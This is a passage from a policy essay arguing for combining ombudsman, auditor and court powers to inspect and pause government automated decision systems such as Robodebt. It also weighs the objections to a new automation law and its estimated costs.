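An ombudsman can look beyond the case of the person who complained, as Anderson did with the cancelled income-support payments, but DSS misled his predecessor's office about Robodebt. An ombudsman who had checked a few hundred debts against payslips would have depended less on the department's honesty. Auditors have long worked from samples, but their audits often come late. The National Audit Office measured HMRC's mistakes with child benefit only after families had lost their payments.

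A dedicated regulator can also act late. EU data protection authorities can order an agency to stop processing personal data. The Dutch authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality in the childcare-benefit system, eleven months after the government resigned over the affair. The fine also moved money from one part of the state to another, so it is unlikely to deter officials much.

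No single body does well on every measure, so combining their powers makes sense. The ombudsman or the auditor could examine a random sample of decisions from each high-risk system every year. If that body found signs of an unlawful rule or a dangerous error rate, it could halt adverse decisions for ten working days, and a court could extend or lift the halt.

Ministers might object that an unelected official could then interrupt a programme that Parliament had approved, but the short time limit and the court's involvement largely address this. Agencies might also be less open with an ombudsman who can give them orders, though DSS was not very open even when the ombudsman had no such power.

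### The case against a new law

Agencies can change a policy in months, whereas a new law takes years. Australia has spent more than three years considering recommendation 17.1. In that time, the Digital Transformation Agency has introduced an impact assessment and made it compulsory for AI. Those who prefer policy can also argue that a statute written around one kind of software will soon be out of date, although this is less of a problem for a law that covers every automated decision system.

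The complaint about duplication is fair. An Australian agency that uses a fraud score may soon have to describe it in an AI transparency statement, a privacy policy and its freedom-of-information material, and Chaney's register would add a fourth place. One public entry should satisfy all four duties.

The UK government used a similar argument in December 2024 against a private member's bill from Lord Clement-Jones. Computer Weekly reported that his bill would have required published impact assessments, a transparency register and an independent service to settle disputes over automated decisions, and that the technology minister, Baroness Jones, replied that mandatory transparency records and the government's own data bill were sufficient. The government's bill became law in 2025, but it also permitted more automation, so it was an imperfect substitute.

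The cost depends heavily on which duties a law contains. If 23 agencies had five high-risk systems each, assessing all 115 systems at 40 hours each would take 4,600 hours. Auditing 400 decisions from each system, at half an hour a decision, would take another 23,000 hours. Together, the assessments and audits would occupy about 16 full-time staff for a year. At A$150,000 per person, that is roughly A$2.4 million, compared with A$475 million in extra compensation for Robodebt alone.

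Explanations and human reviews would cost far more, because their costs grow with the number of people affected. Chaney accepts that a large number of reviews could burden the government, and suggests that some low-risk decisions may not need review rights. Notices are cheap, since the agency can add them to the decision letter. Anderson does not think the risk of sending people too many notices justifies leaving them out.

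A harder objection to a new law is that Robodebt was already illegal. Officials who hid advice about the Social Security Act could have hidden advice about an automation law too. Anderson also warns that a mandatory format for assessments provides "no guarantee of meaningful safeguards", and he sees assessments as a supplement to legislation that states clearly when agencies may automate. A new law is therefore worth passing mainly if it gives someone outside the agency the power to inspect a system and stop it, since another compulsory form would add little.

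Parliament can also make exceptions to any general law. Anderson wants the framework to ban the automation of decisions that require discretion, but the NDIS legislation of August 2026 already allows computers to make "evaluative determinations". A minister who wants such an exception should have to identify it in the bill and publish the Ombudsman's opinion before Parliament votes.
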